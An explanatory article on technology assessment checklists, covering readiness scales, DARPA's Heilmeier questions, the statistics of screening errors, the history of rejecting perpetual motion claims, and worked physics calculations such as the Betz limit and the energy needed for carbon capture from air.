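# Technology assessment checklists: judging new technologies on physics, prototypes, industrial scale-up and side effects

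## What does a technology assessment checklist ask?

A technology assessment checklist is a set of questions that people put to a proposed technology before they pay for it or permit its use. It belongs to the wider practice of technology assessment: the study of what a technology can do and what consequences its use would have, with the aim of informing a decision. Defence ministries use such lists when they buy equipment, research agencies when they choose projects, and parliaments when they want to know what a new technology will bring. The lists differ a good deal, but much of what they ask comes down to four questions, usually in this order:

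1. Does the proposal fit known physics?
2. Does a prototype work?
3. Can industry make it at scale, at a bearable cost?
4. What else will it do to people and the environment?

This sequence of four questions combines published lists, none of which contains exactly these four. There is no standard list either. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed existing practice for two handbooks. It found no widely accepted process for judging how mature a technology is (*Technology Readiness Assessment Guide*, 2020) and no single agreed approach to studying a technology's effects (*Technology Assessment Design Handbook*, 2021).

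Each of the four is a screening question, so its answer can stop a proposal or send it on to the next question. This screening only works if everyone knows what counts as an answer.

### What counts as an answer

To answer the physics question, an assessor calculates how much energy and material the promised performance would need and compares the result with what nature allows. A patent or an inventor's confidence is no substitute. The calculation takes little work and can rule out a technology immediately. It cannot show that the device will work, since many machines that break no natural law have never run properly.

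To answer the prototype question, someone has to build the technology, run it and record what it does. The test conditions matter as much as the measurements. Engineers call test conditions a "relevant environment" when they reproduce the stresses of real use that matter most to the technology. For example, running a pump for a week on clean water in a laboratory doesn't show whether it can handle sand. GAO reports that many programme managers and developers assume they can deliver advanced upgrades on a tight budget without evidence that the technology will perform where people will use it.

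At industrial scale, the evidence is a production record. One working unit shows only that somebody could make one, perhaps by hand and at any price. For a chemical or energy process, the record starts with a pilot plant, a small production unit that engineers build to learn how the process behaves before designing a full-size plant. It continues with the pioneer plant, the first commercial-scale plant to use the process. For manufactured goods, the US Department of Defense's *MRL TRL Definitions* indicates what a good record contains. All the materials must be available, and the manufacturing processes must have been proven on a pilot line, before low-rate production begins. iNEMI's *Manufacturing Readiness Levels (MRLs)*, a version for electronics makers, adds a stable supply chain and a cost model that the maker has checked against actual data.

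A young technology has no such record, so assessors have to estimate. They may extrapolate from a learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. Or they may base a forecast on the results of a reference class, a set of past projects similar to the proposal. Both are weaker evidence than a record, and a checklist should mark them as estimates.

The fourth and last question, about side effects, requires a study of consequences. A side effect is an unintended consequence of making, using or discarding a technology, and it may affect people who never bought the product. GAO suggests asking what unintended consequences may arise and whether outcomes differ between regions, economic sectors or social groups. Its teams have investigated this through literature reviews, interviews, site visits, surveys and expert meetings. For a study of cleaner chemical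 processes, one team questioned companies, regulators and campaigners and toured federal laboratories. Such work seldom produces a clear pass or fail. A calculation can show that a machine needs more energy than it has, but no study can establish by itself how much pollution is too much. Somebody has to set that limit before an assessment can reject a technology for its side effects.

Fontus, a bottle that mounts on a bicycle frame and condenses moisture from the passing air, shows how the four fit together. Kristof Retezár, an industrial design student in Vienna, created it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Self-filling water bottle turns air into water as you ride your bike* put its yield at up to two cups of drinking water an hour, under the right conditions. Does the passing air hold enough water, and can the bottle's small solar-powered cooler extract it at that rate? How much water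 would a cyclist measure in the bottle after riding with it on an ordinary day? Could a factory make thousands of them at a price cyclists would pay? Is water from roadside air safe to drink, and what happens to the electronics when the owner throws the bottle away?

The sales campaign addressed these questions in a different order. Live Science's *Self-Filling Water Bottle Converts Humid Air into Drinkable H2O* listed early-bird prices of $165 and $200 on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo and an estimated delivery date of April 2017, all of which belong to the third question. Digital Trends' *This water bottle fills itself by harvesting moisture from the air* described two designs that looked like finished products, but that appearance answers none of the four questions. Digital Trends later added to its headline that the bottle probably doesn't work.

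### Three instruments with one name

People use the word "checklist" for maturity scales, funders' questions and impact assessments. These inform different decisions, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

A maturity scale rates how far a technology has developed. The best known, the technology readiness level (TRL), grew out of work at NASA and has nine steps, from basic principles observed (1) to proven in actual operation (9). A companion scale, the manufacturing readiness level (MRL), rates how ready a product is to be manufactured. The main users are organisations that buy or build large systems: the US defence and energy departments, NASA, and firms in aerospace, shipping, oil and gas, and electronics. They use the scales to decide whether to move a project into its next, more expensive phase. GAO recommends that a technology reach at least TRL 6,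 and preferably TRL 7, before anyone starts to develop a product around it. A low rating tends to delay a proposal rather than end it, because the manager can switch to a more mature alternative, agree on looser requirements with the user, or keep working on the technology.

The TRL scale also doesn't measure whether the remaining steps are possible. MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and its *TMaF Overview* (2025) describes TRL 2 as a level at which applications may have no proof or detailed analysis behind them. A sound idea that nobody has yet developed and a perpetual motion machine could therefore both be rated TRL 2. The scale is especially uninformative about speculative proposals, meaning proposed technologies of which no working version, even in part, can yet be built and tested, because they will be rated low whatever their merits.

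MITRE's framework is nonetheless about the closest published match to the four-question list, because it turns each scale into a plain question. The TRL question, "Proven under mission conditions?", corresponds to the prototype question, and the MRL question, "Produceable at relevant cost, scale, and schedule?", corresponds to the scale question. The other three concern the customer: whether procurement partners have committed themselves, whether the technology meets a funded requirement, and whether soldiers will adopt it. In the *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026), MITRE keeps all five and promises another for software. The framework has no separate question for physics or for side effects on outsiders.

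New scales keep appearing. In August 2025 the Pentagon adopted one for the people who must operate a technology, as its research and engineering office announced in *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). Agencies have also begun to use the scales for something closer to screening. Defense Acquisition (2025) reports that OE-I, a US defence office, set minimum entry and exit levels on MITRE's framework for its 2025 call for proposals and required each team to assess itself. Self-assessment saves the office work, but the teams rating themselves are also seeking its funding.

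Funders use questions to make an earlier decision, whether to pay for research at all. DARPA, the US defence research agency, uses the standard example, the *Heilmeier Catechism*, to think through every proposed research programme. It is named after a 1970s director of the agency and has eight questions: What are you trying to do, without jargon? How do people do it today, and what are the limits? What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed? Who cares? What are the risks? What will it cost? How long will it take? What mid-term and final "exams" would reveal success? ARPA-H (2024), the corresponding agency for health research, uses the same catechism.

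The answers are a prose argument, and an official judges how convincing it is. Physics and prototypes come up only as reasons to expect success. Side effects may not come up at all, because "What are the risks?" can easily mean the risk that the project fails. Unlike the four-question sequence, the catechism includes a comparison with current practice, which matters because a device can work, sell at a fair price and harm nobody, and still be worse than what people already have.

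Impact assessments start with the effects of a technology on society, the environment and the economy, including indirect and delayed ones. Their usual readers are parliaments and governments. GAO explains that members of Congress use its assessments to allocate research money, inform legislation or develop a national strategy. GAO may set out policy options but does not recommend one. An impact assessment can include a maturity scale, although a technology's TRL does not indicate its social effects. For a report on climate engineering, a GAO team assigned readiness levels to methods of removing carbon dioxide and of reflecting sunlight, and also used interviews and a public opinion survey.

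### Two ways to be wrong

Any screening question can lead to a false acceptance, where a proposal passes but later fails or does unacceptable harm, or a false rejection, where a proposal that would have succeeded is stopped. These names are safer than the statistical terms "Type I error" and "Type II error", which are not used consistently. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, call the rejection of a good project a Type I error, while in drug regulation a Type I error is the approval of a drug that does not work.

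The economists Sah and Stiglitz worked out how the arrangement of screens affects the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a project passes a single screen. If two screens stand in series, a project must pass both, which happens with probability *p*². If they stand in parallel, a project that fails one can still pass the other, so it gets through with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, or 2*p* − *p*². The difference is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is positive unless *p* is 0 or 1. Screens in series therefore let through fewer projects than screens in parallel, both bad and good.

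To pass a four-question checklist, a proposal must pass every question. Suppose a sound proposal has a 90% chance of passing each question, an unsound one has a 50% chance, and the mistakes are independent. About 6% of unsound proposals then pass all four (0.5⁴), as do about 66% of sound ones (0.9⁴). The checklist therefore rejects most unsound proposals, but also about a third of the sound ones. Committees face the same trade-off. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) points out that requiring a larger majority reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

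How strict an assessment should be depends on the consequences of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a technology. If a success brings a gain *G* and a failure a loss *L*, accepting has a positive expected value when the chance of success exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). An investor who can lose the stake but might gain ten times as much needs only a chance above one in eleven, about 9%. A body that counts the harm from a bad product as nine times the benefit from a good one needs a chance above 90%. Both can reason correctly from the same evidence and reach opposite decisions.

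A research funder is in a position closer to the investor's. DARPA introduces the catechism by saying that "big rewards means taking big risks", and the mid-term exam lets it stop a bad project before spending the whole budget. A regulator's mistakes affect more people, since false acceptance puts people at risk who had no part in the decision. False rejection is also harder to undo. Sah and Stiglitz point out that when one firm turns down a profitable idea, another may take it up, but when a single bureau decides for everyone, the idea stays unused.

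Even for a regulator, no single approval threshold is right for every disease. US drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a treatment that has no effect. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) weighed the harm of that error against the harm of withholding a drug that works, using data on the burden of each disease. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and for which they assumed no existing therapy, they calculated that the best threshold was 27.9%. For less deadly conditions such as prostate cancer, they found that 2.5% was already too permissive. The FDA has only partly adopted this kind of reasoning. Its recent draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which can combine earlier evidence with new results, still requires a limit on false approvals when the analysis uses no informative earlier evidence, according to *Considering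 some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026).

Hardly anyone follows up the proposals they turned down, so measured rates of both errors are rare. *Selection Regimes and Selection Errors* is an exception, covering 3,580 funding decisions at AppCampus, a Finnish programme that gave grants to developers of phone apps. Of the 427 funded apps, 59.5% failed, meaning they never came out or drew fewer than 10,000 downloads. Only 0.8% of the rejected apps went on to pass 500,000 downloads, but so many were rejected that this comes to roughly 25 apps, compared with roughly 30 among the funded ones. The number of false rejections may well be higher, since most rejected apps never came out and some of them might have done well with the money.

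AppCampus also tried to improve its screening by adding a preselection round and giving more weight to applicants' track records. Submissions got better, yet the share of funded apps that failed rose from 49.7% to 59.2%, and the share of rejected apps that succeeded rose from 0.8% to 2.5%. The better pool probably explains some of the second increase, but it cannot explain the first, which is also the opposite of what the series model predicts for an extra screen. The study's explanation is that evaluators relied too much on past success in a market with a lot of luck in it, while some established developers submitted marginal projects and put less effort into them. Apps are very different from reactors or water bottles, since their success depends more on taste than on physics. But the AppCampus case still violates the model's assumption that proposals stay the same when the screen changes.

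## Where did these checklists come from?

The four questions come from groups with different problems. Scientific academies received more hopeless inventions than they could examine, legislators wanted warning of what technologies would do, engineers had to hand unfinished technology to one another, and research funders had to choose between proposals. The lists overlap so little because each group wrote questions for its own purpose.

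### Refusing to examine perpetual motion

Scientists rejected proposals on physical grounds long before anyone wrote a readiness scale. These proposals were usually for perpetual motion machines, which would run forever and do useful work without a source of energy. In the early eighteenth century, even excellent scientists disagreed about whether such a machine was possible, and the German inventor Johann Bessler, who called himself Orffyreus, took advantage of their disagreement.

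From 1712 Orffyreus exhibited large wheels that he said were kept turning forever by weights hidden inside. *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man* (Jenkins, 2013) describes how he persuaded many eminent people. The mathematician Gottfried Leibniz visited him in 1714 and advised a test lasting several weeks under strict guard. The ruler of Hesse-Kassel, who became Orffyreus's patron, held such a test in 1717–18. He sealed the room containing the wheel, and when he opened it weeks later the wheel was turning rapidly. Willem 's Gravesande, a professor at Leiden, examined the wheel in 1721 and wrote to Isaac Newton that no external power was driving it. In 1727 Orffyreus's maid ran away and revealed that she and other members of the household had always turned the wheels from the next room.

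's Gravesande had a theoretical reason to believe in the wheel. He thought the effect a moving body could produce was proportional to its mass times its speed, *mv*. A body that falls from height *h* reaches a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so a fall of four feet produces only twice the speed of a fall of one foot. Suppose a weight descends four feet in four drops of one foot. By his measure, the drops deliver four units of motion in total, but throwing the weight back up four feet takes only two, leaving two to drive a machine. He then dropped weights into wax and clay, measured the dents, and found that the effect grows with *mv*² instead. By that measure, the drops deliver four units and the return throw takes four, so nothing is left to drive a machine. He withdrew his argument in 1722 but kept defending the wheel, whose motion he now attributed to an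 unknown force.

John Desaguliers, who ran experiments for the Royal Society in London, had meanwhile published a simpler objection. A machine driven only by gravity must keep lowering its centre of mass, but a wheel's centre of mass is back at its starting height after each full turn.

Later in the century the Academy of Sciences in Paris stopped examining such claims one by one. On 3 May 1775 its members voted to accept no more papers on squaring the circle, which means using a ruler and compass to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. Jacob (2005) reports in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* that the Academy had received more than 300 papers on the subject since 1686. The one that prompted the vote came from a servant of the Duke of Orléans, who had calculated π as 256/81 by assuming that the square root of any quantity is one eighth of it.

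The minute of the vote mentions "similar" subjects but bans only papers on the circle. Jacob nevertheless reports that the ban also covered perpetual motion and trisecting an angle, and Schaffer's (1995) history of perpetual motion, *The show that never ends*, traces it to the Academy's printed proceedings for 1775. The rule was certainly in force by 1852, when an American consul asked about a prize the Academy had supposedly offered for perpetual motion. According to Scientific American's *Perpetual Motion*, the members replied unanimously that there was no prize and that they had a rule against considering the subject.

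Only one of the Academy's four published reasons was mathematical. James Gregory and Newton had proved a related problem impossible, which suggested that squaring the circle was impossible too, but nobody proved that until 1882. The other three reasons were practical. Over seventy years, the members had learned that refuting false solutions did not discourage their authors. They also wanted to end a rumour that governments had promised large rewards, and to protect families from being ruined by relatives obsessed with the problem. Jacob doubts this danger was widespread, since only about ten of the roughly 150 authors she identified behaved unreasonably.

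The Academy therefore saved its members' time by accepting a small risk of wrongly rejecting a submission, even though it did not yet have a proof. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert led the members who favoured a ban, while others wanted to keep explaining to authors where they had gone wrong.

### Advice for legislators

A ban on impossible machines doesn't help people assess machines that work. In the 1960s, members of the US Congress wanted to know how working technologies would affect society while there was still time to act. Emilio Daddario, who chaired the House subcommittee on science and research, asked the National Academy of Sciences for a study. The Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks chaired the panel that wrote it.

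According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technology* (1969), the panel first planned to examine past failures to foresee a technology's effects and work out how people could have done better. It abandoned the plan because technologies and their effects varied too much for any manageable number of cases to represent them. A universal checklist of side effects is hard to write for the same reason, since questions drawn from one set of failures may not fit the next.

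The panel designed an organisation instead. It decided early against a highly centralised one, because companies and government agencies already assess technology whenever they develop, use or regulate it. It wanted an agency that would identify the most important problems and make everyone else's criteria broader and more consistent. Its members could not agree whether this agency should belong mainly to the president or to Congress. They also discussed what makes existing assessments go wrong, including failures of imagination, poor data, competitive pressure and costs that the market leaves outsiders to bear.

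In 1971 MITRE, the non-profit that now publishes the five-question readiness framework, delivered a step-by-step method for such studies to the White House. The following year Congress created its own agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and Daddario became its first director. OTA wrote studies for congressional committees until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. GAO took up the work with a trial study in 2002 and formed a dedicated science and technology team in 2019.

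European parliaments set up similar offices. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology in London dates from 1989 and the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment from 1990. Both offices and GAO were still publishing in 2025.

These bodies write a separate study of each technology instead of using a fixed list. Short lists about side effects came mostly from critics of modern technology, including Wendell Berry, Ursula Franklin and the participants in the Megatechnology conferences.

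### From space missions to European grants

In the 1970s, NASA's researchers developed new technology that its mission managers then failed to use. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) traces the solution to the flight readiness review, in which engineers check that a vehicle is fit to fly. In 1969, while planning a space station, NASA staff suggested a similar review to establish whether the necessary technology was ready. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, the researcher Stan Sadin devised the first technology readiness scale in 1974. It had seven levels, which nobody formally defined until 1989.

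The 1989 definitions appeared in a paper by Sadin and two colleagues at NASA headquarters. NASA managers had compared successful and failed handovers and found that handovers tended to succeed when the researchers had brought the technology close to flight readiness. The paper also proposed that NASA develop some technologies before any mission needed them. A future mission manager would need to know how far each one had come, and could use the levels to find out.

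In this original version, the level a technology had to reach before it could fly depended on its type. Electronic circuits could fly after ground tests in a simulated environment, at level 5, while a propulsion system needed level 6 and preferably level 7. NASA also let its research programmes overlap. Basic programmes covered levels 1 to 4 and more focused ones covered levels 3 to 7, so a technology did not have to move from one to the other at a fixed level.

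John Mankins of NASA added levels 8 and 9 in the late 1980s. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, then described each of the nine with an example and a rough indication of cost. The European Union later adopted its own wording:

| Level | NASA, 1989 | NASA, 1995 | European Union, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Basic principles observed | Basic principles observed |
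| 2 | Potential application validated | Concept or application formulated | Concept formulated |
| 3 | Concept proved by analysis or experiment | Concept proved by analysis and experiment | Concept proved by experiment |
| 4 | Component works in a laboratory | Component works in a laboratory | Technology works in a laboratory |
| 5 | Component works in simulated or real space conditions | Component works in a relevant environment | Technology works in a relevant environment |
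| 6 | System adequate in a simulated environment | Model or prototype works in a relevant environment | Technology demonstrated in a relevant environment |
| 7 | System adequate in space | Prototype works in space | Prototype works in its operational environment |
| 8 | (none) | Finished system qualified for flight | System complete and qualified |
| 9 | (none) | System proven on a mission | System proven in operation, or competitive manufacturing for some technologies |

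Small changes in wording altered what a rating means. In 1989, a technology reached level 2 when someone had validated a potential application. By 1995, someone only had to have formulated one, so an unproven idea can now qualify. At the top of the scale, a European TRL 9 can refer to competitive manufacturing, which NASA's scale does not cover.

Mankins also warned that the steps differ greatly in cost. He expected TRL 4 to cost several times as much as TRL 3, and TRL 5 several times as much again, with TRL 8 usually the most expensive. Boeing's experience fits this pattern. Héder cites a 2008 review by one of the company's chief scientists, who found that most projects reached TRL 6, two thirds of the way up the nine-level scale, before Boeing had committed even 10% of the total funds.

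The scale spread beyond NASA because large customers demanded it. By the late 1990s several US weapons programmes were badly late and over budget. The Comanche helicopter took about twice the expected time and money. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to investigate. GAO studied 23 technologies and recommended in 1999 that the Pentagon use NASA's scale and accept nothing below TRL 7, a stricter minimum than the TRL 6 allowed in GAO's 2020 guide. Suppliers such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin had to adopt the scale too. The European Space Agency followed in the mid-2000s, and an international standard for space systems appeared in 2013.

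In 2011 an expert group with members from large industrial companies recommended that the European Union use the technology readiness level (TRL) scale for all the research and development it funded. The group wanted to close what it called the "valley of death", the gap between Europe's strong basic research and its weak record of turning results into products. Many of the companies already used TRLs in their work as suppliers to space and military agencies. From 2014 the EU's research programme, Horizon 2020, used TRLs to set the start and end points of many projects, in fields as different as nanotechnology and transport.

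### What the scale lost as it spread

Héder argues that the scale became less concrete at each of these steps. NASA and the Pentagon had guidelines specifying the evidence required for each level, and they used assessors from outside the development team. NASA also set different thresholds for different kinds of component. The EU applied the scale to dozens of fields without such guidelines or separate thresholds. Héder predicted that applicants would exploit the resulting vagueness to get funding.

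The EU also ignored what NASA knew about cost. One Horizon 2020 scheme offered grants of typically €1–2 million to take technologies from TRL 6 to TRL 9. Other parts of the programme offered about the same amount for moving from TRL 4 to TRL 6, although Héder estimates that the later stages cost more than ten times as much.

Another problem is that most technologies never reach the top of the scale. NASA's 1991 plan assumed that managers would end projects worth 15–20% of the basic research budget every year to make room for new ones. At that rate, a project's chance of being stopped within five years is between 56% (1 − 0.85⁵) and 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), a little higher than Héder's rough figure of 50–60%. He also calculated that 66% of technologies would reach the top if 5% dropped out at each of the eight steps from TRL 1 to TRL 9 (0.95⁸), falling to 17% if 20% dropped out at each step (0.8⁸).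 The EU's expert group set no acceptable drop-out rate, and at one point described the return on investment from the demonstration stage as "de-facto guaranteed".

Some of Héder's objections apply to the scale wherever people use it. A rating holds only if the environment stays the same, which is roughly true of space but not of computing. SHA-1 is a method of producing short digital fingerprints that reveal whether someone has altered a file. It would once have deserved TRL 9, but by 2015 computing had become so cheap that an attacker could produce a forgery for about $100,000. Héder concludes that a rating for information technology should always include an environment and a date.

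Rating each part separately is also a poor guide to how the parts work together. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because some components used metric units and others imperial ones, although the individual technologies were mature. A technology at TRL 9 can also still fail commercially. Australia's renewable energy agency therefore created a separate six-step index of commercial readiness, which runs from a hypothetical business case to an investment that banks regard as routine.

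The scale's defenders mostly point to its value as a common language. Tony Strazisar, a senior technologist at NASA, called it a "commonly understood method" for telling partners how mature a technology is. He added that industry and the US Air Force had tailored some definitions to their needs while staying close to NASA's scale, so it can be adapted without losing its meaning. Even Héder grants that a shared vocabulary could help in Europe, where engineering education and company cultures vary between countries. He also thinks the scale encourages testing and documentation where good guidelines exist.

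His evidence that the scale works in defence and space is weaker. He infers this from its wide adoption there and the lack of critical papers, but many suppliers adopted it because their customers required it. He may also make NASA's practice seem more uniform than it is. He says NASA generally hands technology over at TRL 7, but according to Strazisar, NASA's aeronautics programmes have no firm rule for when a technology leaves fundamental research. It usually does so at TRL 3 or 4, and the programmes share knowledge with industry at every level.

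Héder's forecast of harm in Europe rests on argument rather than results, because hardly any of the affected projects had finished when he wrote. The EU has since kept TRLs in Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020, where they help determine which projects can apply for which grants.

### Heilmeier's questions and their revisers

A maturity scale does little to help an agency that funds ideas at the bottom of the scale. George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, had to choose between such ideas. He was an engineer whose early work at the electronics company RCA had laid the foundation for liquid crystal displays.

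None of the eight questions in his catechism directly matches the four screening questions, and physics, prototypes and side effects come up only in passing, if at all. The cost question covers the research project but not the manufacture of the finished product. Some of these gaps are reasonable for a research funder, which cannot demand a working prototype from people asking for money to build one. The lack of a question about side effects is harder to defend, because a funder can ask about them at any stage.

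Several people who have worked at DARPA and similar agencies have tried to fill that gap. The Learning Agency's *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0?* collects their suggestions. Jason Matheny, when he directed IARPA, the equivalent agency for US intelligence, added a question about how others might misperceive or misuse a programme and how to prevent it. ARPA-H adopted that question and added one about how to address cost, accessibility and user experience so that everyone could benefit. Russell Shilling, a former DARPA programme officer who moved into education research, wanted to ask how a solution would scale across a broad range of students and what ethical risks it carried, including to privacy.

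Other proposals concern the purpose of the research. Vincent Sabio, a former DARPA programme manager, would require applicants to state the problem they want to solve, because a programme can meet its stated goal without solving anyone's problem. John Garofolo, who managed a programme at IARPA, wrote in a reader's comment in January 2026 that at the US standards institute NIST he had also asked what would happen if nobody pursued the idea. That question makes reviewers consider what would be lost by rejecting a good idea, which none of the original eight questions explicitly asks them to do.

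The veterans disagree about how binding such a list should be. Bob Douglass, also formerly of DARPA, treats it as a first filter, after which an agency can consider legal, ethical and safety questions. Adam Russell, a former acting deputy director of ARPA-H, would let each agency add questions but wants it to apply them consistently. Christian Macedonia, another former DARPA manager, would let applicants argue that their programme should be exempt from the whole list. This could protect unusual ideas, but the weakest applicants would gain the most from an exemption. Nobody in the discussion proposed a question about physics.

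Heilmeier's questions about cost and duration have a different weakness. In basic research, nobody can know the answers in advance, because the researchers don't yet know what work they will need to do. If a funder insists on figures, applicants may supply the ones they think the funder will accept. One suggested remedy is to ask instead what similar projects cost and how long they took. A reviewer can check those figures, although novel research may have no close precedents. Even then, it helps to ask why nobody has already done the work. "Nobody thought of it" is usually a poor answer, but a good one might be that a necessary instrument has only just become available.

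### Ranking by experience

The roboticist Rodney Brooks also drew on past experience for the short set of rules he published in *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology's Commercial Success* (2018). Brooks co-founded the robot maker iRobot and directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT. He ranks a technology by how far people have already taken it. If physics suggests that it will work but nobody has demonstrated it in a laboratory, it is a long way off. If it exists only as prototypes, it is still distant. If versions are already in use at scale and it mostly needs gradual refinement, it may be available fairly soon, if people want it.

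These steps resemble a shortened TRL scale, but Brooks also considers how much of the surrounding system would have to change. He judged electric cars relatively easy because manufacturers had a century of experience with brakes, windscreen wipers and seats, and roads, insurance and driving licences already existed. Reusable rockets also had precedents. The Apollo lunar module landed upright in 1969, the experimental DC-X rocket took off and landed vertically several times in the 1990s, and missiles had used the same type of steering fins as SpaceX's Falcon rocket since the 1970s.

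Nuclear fusion shows why Brooks gives so little weight to physics alone. Physicists have known since the 1950s that fusion works, because it powers the sun and hydrogen bombs, but when Brooks wrote, no one had built a practical fusion power station. His other hard case was the Hyperloop, a proposal to send passenger capsules through a tube with most of the air removed. He thought engineers could probably master each component. But they would have to develop many of them from scratch, including an airtight tube hundreds of kilometres long, life support and a way to rescue people from a stranded capsule, and then make them all work together.

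Brooks admits that even an easy technology can be slow to spread. By 1996, engineers had fully defined IPv6, a new system of internet addresses to replace one that was running out of numbers. At the end of 2017, it carried from under 2% to just over 20% of traffic, depending on where one measured. Most organisations had not switched, although they could have.

The rules are more useful for estimating when a technology will arrive than for deciding whether to fund it. Every radical idea starts without a demonstration, so a funder who rejected everything in Brooks's lowest category would never support the research that could move an idea out of it. Brooks wants governments and investors to avoid plans that depend on a distant technology arriving soon, not to reject every idea in that category. He also discusses some social consequences, such as the special lanes that self-driving cars might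 need, but treats them as obstacles to adoption rather than harms to weigh against the benefits.

The table below compares the lists with the four screening questions. "Indirectly" means an answer may cover the point although no question requires it.

| List | Physics | Prototype | Industrial scale and cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Academy's ban (1775) | Yes, for whole subjects at once | No | No | No |
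| Heilmeier's questions (1975–77) | Indirectly | Indirectly | Cost of the research only | Indirectly |
| NASA's nine levels (1995) | Partly, at TRL 1–3 | Yes | No | No |
| EU version of the levels (2014) | Partly, at TRL 1–3 | Yes | For some technologies, at TRL 9 | No |
| Brooks's rules (2018) | Taken for granted | Yes | Yes | Only as obstacles to adoption |
| ARPA-H's version of Heilmeier | Indirectly | Indirectly | Partly, as cost to users | Yes, as misuse and unequal access |
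| MITRE's five questions (2025) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parliamentary impact studies | Varies by study | Varies by study | Varies by study | Yes |

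## Is the proposal physically sound?

Few of the published lists include a direct question about physics. CleanTechnica's *Technology Red Flags*, by the energy consultant Michael Barnard, does, and it starts with whether a proposal exceeds known physical limits. Barnard tells readers to look up the natural limits in the field and compare them with the promoter's claims. He adds that no single warning sign guarantees that a technology will fail. That is fair for most of his signs, such as a lapsed patent, but too lenient for this one, because a machine that has to create energy to do its job cannot work.

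An assessor who finds a problem with the physics should say exactly what it is, because each of the three possible verdicts requires a different decision.

The worst verdict is that the proposal breaks a well-tested law, as perpetual motion machines do. The assessor can end the assessment there, unless other people have measured the claimed effect so carefully that the law itself is in doubt.

A proposal may also describe a device that could work but claim that it exceeds a known limit, for example that a wind turbine captures 80% of the wind's energy. The assessor should check that the limit applies to this design, then lower the claim to the limit and ask whether the device is still worth having.

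Finally, physics may allow a result that no known mechanism would produce. This is true of much of molecular manufacturing, the idea of building products atom by atom. Such a proposal may deserve research money, but a buyer should not base plans on it.

### Four limits that do most of the work

A bounding calculation works out the best result that any device could achieve, however well someone built it. Four limits cover a large share of energy and climate proposals:

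| Limit | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Energy conservation | Energy out = energy in + energy drawn from storage | A device cannot deliver more energy than it receives, except by running down a store |
| Carnot efficiency | 1 − *T*cold/*T*hot | The largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work, with temperatures in kelvin |
| Betz limit | (16/27) × ½*ρAv*³ | The most power a rotor of area *A* can take from wind of speed *v* and air density *ρ* |
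| Minimum work of separation | *RT* ln(1/*x*) | The least work needed to extract one mole of a gas that makes up a fraction *x* of a mixture, at temperature *T* |

To apply energy conservation, the assessor draws an imaginary boundary around the device and counts all the energy that crosses it. If an input is missed, a machine that works can seem to break the law. A heat pump, for example, can deliver three or four units of heat for each unit of electricity because it draws the rest from the air or ground outside.

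An engine's maximum efficiency, the Carnot efficiency, depends only on the temperatures at which it takes in and releases heat. An engine that runs on geothermal heat at 150 °C (423 K) and releases waste heat at 25 °C (298 K) can convert at most 1 − 298/423, or about 30%, of the heat into work. Better parts cannot raise that limit, although a hotter well could.

The Betz limit exists because a turbine has to let air through. Let *b* be the wind's speed behind the rotor divided by its speed in front. The rotor captures a fraction ½(1 + *b*)(1 − *b*²) of the power in the wind. If *b* is 1, the air has not slowed and the rotor has captured nothing. If the air slows too much, it obstructs the flow and more wind goes around the rotor. The fraction is largest when *b* = 1/3, where it equals 16/27, or 59.3%. In a wind of 8 metres per second, a rotor of 10 square metres faces about 3.1 kW of wind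 power and can capture at most 1.9 kW.

SheerWind claimed that its wind funnel, Invelox, beat this limit, according to CleanTechnica, and later went out of business. A funnel gathers wind from a wider area, so a small rotor inside it can produce more than the formula gives for the rotor's own area. A fair comparison therefore uses the area of the whole structure that faces the wind.

Other proposals face other physical limits. A data centre in orbit, for example, can shed its heat only by radiating it, which sets a minimum size for its radiators.

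Fontus, the self-filling bicycle bottle, is an example of a proposal that breaks no law of physics but fails a simple energy calculation. Its advertised maximum of two cups an hour is about 0.47 kg of water. Condensing a kilogram of water vapour releases roughly 2.45 MJ, so the cooler has to remove heat at about 320 watts, without counting the heat removed in cooling the air. A thermoelectric cooler small enough for a bottle might use about as much electricity as the heat it removes. A good solar panel yields about 200 watts per square metre in full sun, so the bottle would then need about 1.6 square metres of panel.

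An ideal cooler would need far less power. By the Carnot formula, a perfect refrigerator that keeps a surface at 10 °C on a 30 °C day removes about 14 units of heat per unit of electricity. It would need 23 watts, which a panel about the size of an A3 sheet could supply. The advertised yield therefore breaks no physical law, but it is far beyond what such a small cooler can do.

### A worked example: carbon dioxide from air

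Several companies capture carbon dioxide directly from the air so that they can store it underground. Air contains about 420 parts per million of the gas, so *x* is 0.00042. The least work that any capture machine can use follows in three steps:

1. At room temperature (298 K), *RT* is 8.314 × 298, or about 2.48 kJ per mole.
2. 1/*x* is about 2,380, and its natural logarithm is 7.78. Multiplying the two gives 19.3 kJ per mole.
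3. A tonne of carbon dioxide contains about 22,700 moles, so the minimum is 0.44 GJ per tonne, or roughly 120 kWh.

The formula assumes that the machine removes only a trace of the carbon dioxide from each parcel of air. If it removes half, the remaining gas gets steadily harder to extract, and the minimum rises by about 4%.

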